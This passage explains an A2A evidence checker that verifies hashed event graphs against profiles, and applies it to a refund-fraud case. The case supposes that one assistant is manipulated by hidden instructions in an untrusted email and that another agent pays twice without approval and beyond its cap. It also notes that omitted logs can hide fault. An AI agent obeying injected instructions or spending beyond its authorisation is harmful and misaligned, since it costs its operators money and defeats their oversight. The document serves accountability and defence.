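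*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a checker of this second kind for A2A. It works offline on a bundle of preserved evidence, because the agents and their servers may no longer be available when a dispute begins. In the paper's example, a doctor opens a case, the doctor's agent orders a laboratory test, the laboratory's agent returns a result, and the insurer's agent receives the claim.

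The checker turns the bundle into a graph. Each event is a point, and an arrow means that one event is required evidence for another. An arrow from the order to the result, for example, means that the laboratory did the test because of that order, which is a stronger statement than that it came later. The checker then does two separate jobs:

- **Protection:** it recomputes the hashes of the A2A messages, events and arrows, and compares the Merkle root of the events and arrows with a root recorded earlier.
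- **Reconstruction:** it tests whether the graph meets a profile, which lists the required events and arrows, their order and the case they must belong to.

The result is either "supported" or "rejected", with a reason for each failed check.

Alshammari and Bahsi tested one valid bundle and 13 altered ones. The checker accepted the valid bundle and rejected all the others, each time with the expected reason among those it gave. In six bundles, somebody had changed the evidence after hashing it, for example by altering a sequence number or removing the laboratory result. The other seven were faulty before anyone calculated the hashes:

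| Fault in the evidence | Number of bundles |
|---|---|
| a required event is missing (the doctor's opening of the case, the order, the result or a receipt) | 4 |
| an event belongs to another case | 1 |
| the events are in the wrong order | 1 |
| an event refers to a predecessor that isn't there | 1 |

Records can therefore be unaltered and still fail to support a conclusion. In the bundle without a laboratory result, every hash was correct and the root matched, but nothing supported the claim. Similarly, if the companies' profile requires an approval, a delegation and a payment, linked in that order, the checker would reject the fraudulent refund because it has no approval, even though all its records are genuine. It would also reject a genuine approval that belonged to a different customer's refund.

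The taint rule fits the profile less well. A profile specifies what the evidence must contain, but the taint rule also forbids an untrusted email without a later approval. The companies could add a check for this, but the check would pass if A had left out the email.

Even a "supported" verdict depends on several assumptions. The recorded root must come from a trusted source, since anyone who can replace it can alter the evidence and calculate a new root to match. The company that captured the events must have recorded them honestly. The rules must also be the right ones, but the prototype doesn't tie the root to a version of the profile, so the same evidence could get a different verdict if B changed its rules after the payment. The companies should therefore log each version of their rules, as SCITT requires for registration policies.

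The checks appear to be fast, though Alshammari and Bahsi didn't time the complete checker. The reconstruction step alone took a median of 0.263 milliseconds for a chain of 100 events, without recomputing any hashes. A separate program for checking claims took a median of 1.085 milliseconds over 450 runs. The evidence was synthetic, and the researchers designed the faults themselves. The checker also accepted a valid bundle made with the official A2A toolkit for Python, but the agents in that test ran locally and didn't communicate over a network.

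### The refund with one log missing

This example uses the original refund, in which nobody approved anything and B paid $300 twice, but now the companies have followed the first three steps. Both requests have the same task identifier, B copied it into its calls to C, and the receiving company signed for each message. A's requests didn't mention the email. The companies' agreement requires A to report untrusted content, and requires B to get an approval before it pays and to stay within the $500 cap.

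| Missing log | Taint rule | Order rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | proof against A, which didn't report the email | proof against B, which paid without an approval | proof against B, which paid $600 |
| A's | no proof; A is only suspected | proof against B, which received no approval | proof against B |
| B's | proof that A didn't report the email | A sent no approval; B is suspected, but may have obtained one elsewhere | proof against B, from its signed requests and C's payment records |
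| C's | proof that A didn't report the email | proof against B, if B's log contains C's signed confirmations | the same |

A log is strong evidence against the company that wrote it but weak evidence in its favour. If an approval is missing from B's log, that counts against B, but an email missing from A's log proves very little.

When A's log is missing, B still has the signed hash that came with the first request. The hash commits A to the entries before that request, so B can demand to see them. If A produces entries that don't match the hash, B can show that they aren't the originals. If A produces nothing, perhaps blaming a disk failure, it remains under suspicion, but nobody can prove what the entries contained. The companies' contract could treat failure to produce a log within, say, ten days as a breach, so that A would have to pay even if the cause of the fraud was still unknown.

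B's log links A's log to C's because B copied the task identifier into its calls to C. Without the identifier, the investigator could match the records only by amount, account and time. Those matches might persuade a court, but B could argue that the payments belonged to other tasks. If C's log is missing and B has left the second payment out of its own, A's log still contains B's signed reply to the second request, which proves that B accepted the request but not that it paid.

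"Proof against A" means proof against the company. The signatures don't show whether the cause was a compromised model, a software fault or a dishonest employee. If A hands over the email itself, the investigator can look for hidden instructions and may find that A's assistant was manipulated. A would still have broken its duty to report the email, because its mediation layer should have reported it regardless of what the model wrote.

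The logs are most misleading when none is missing but A's operators never logged the email. Every check passes, and the investigator finds that B paid without an approval and exceeded the cap, but finds nothing against A. B would then take all the blame unless an outside record, such as a receipt from A's mail provider, revealed the omission.
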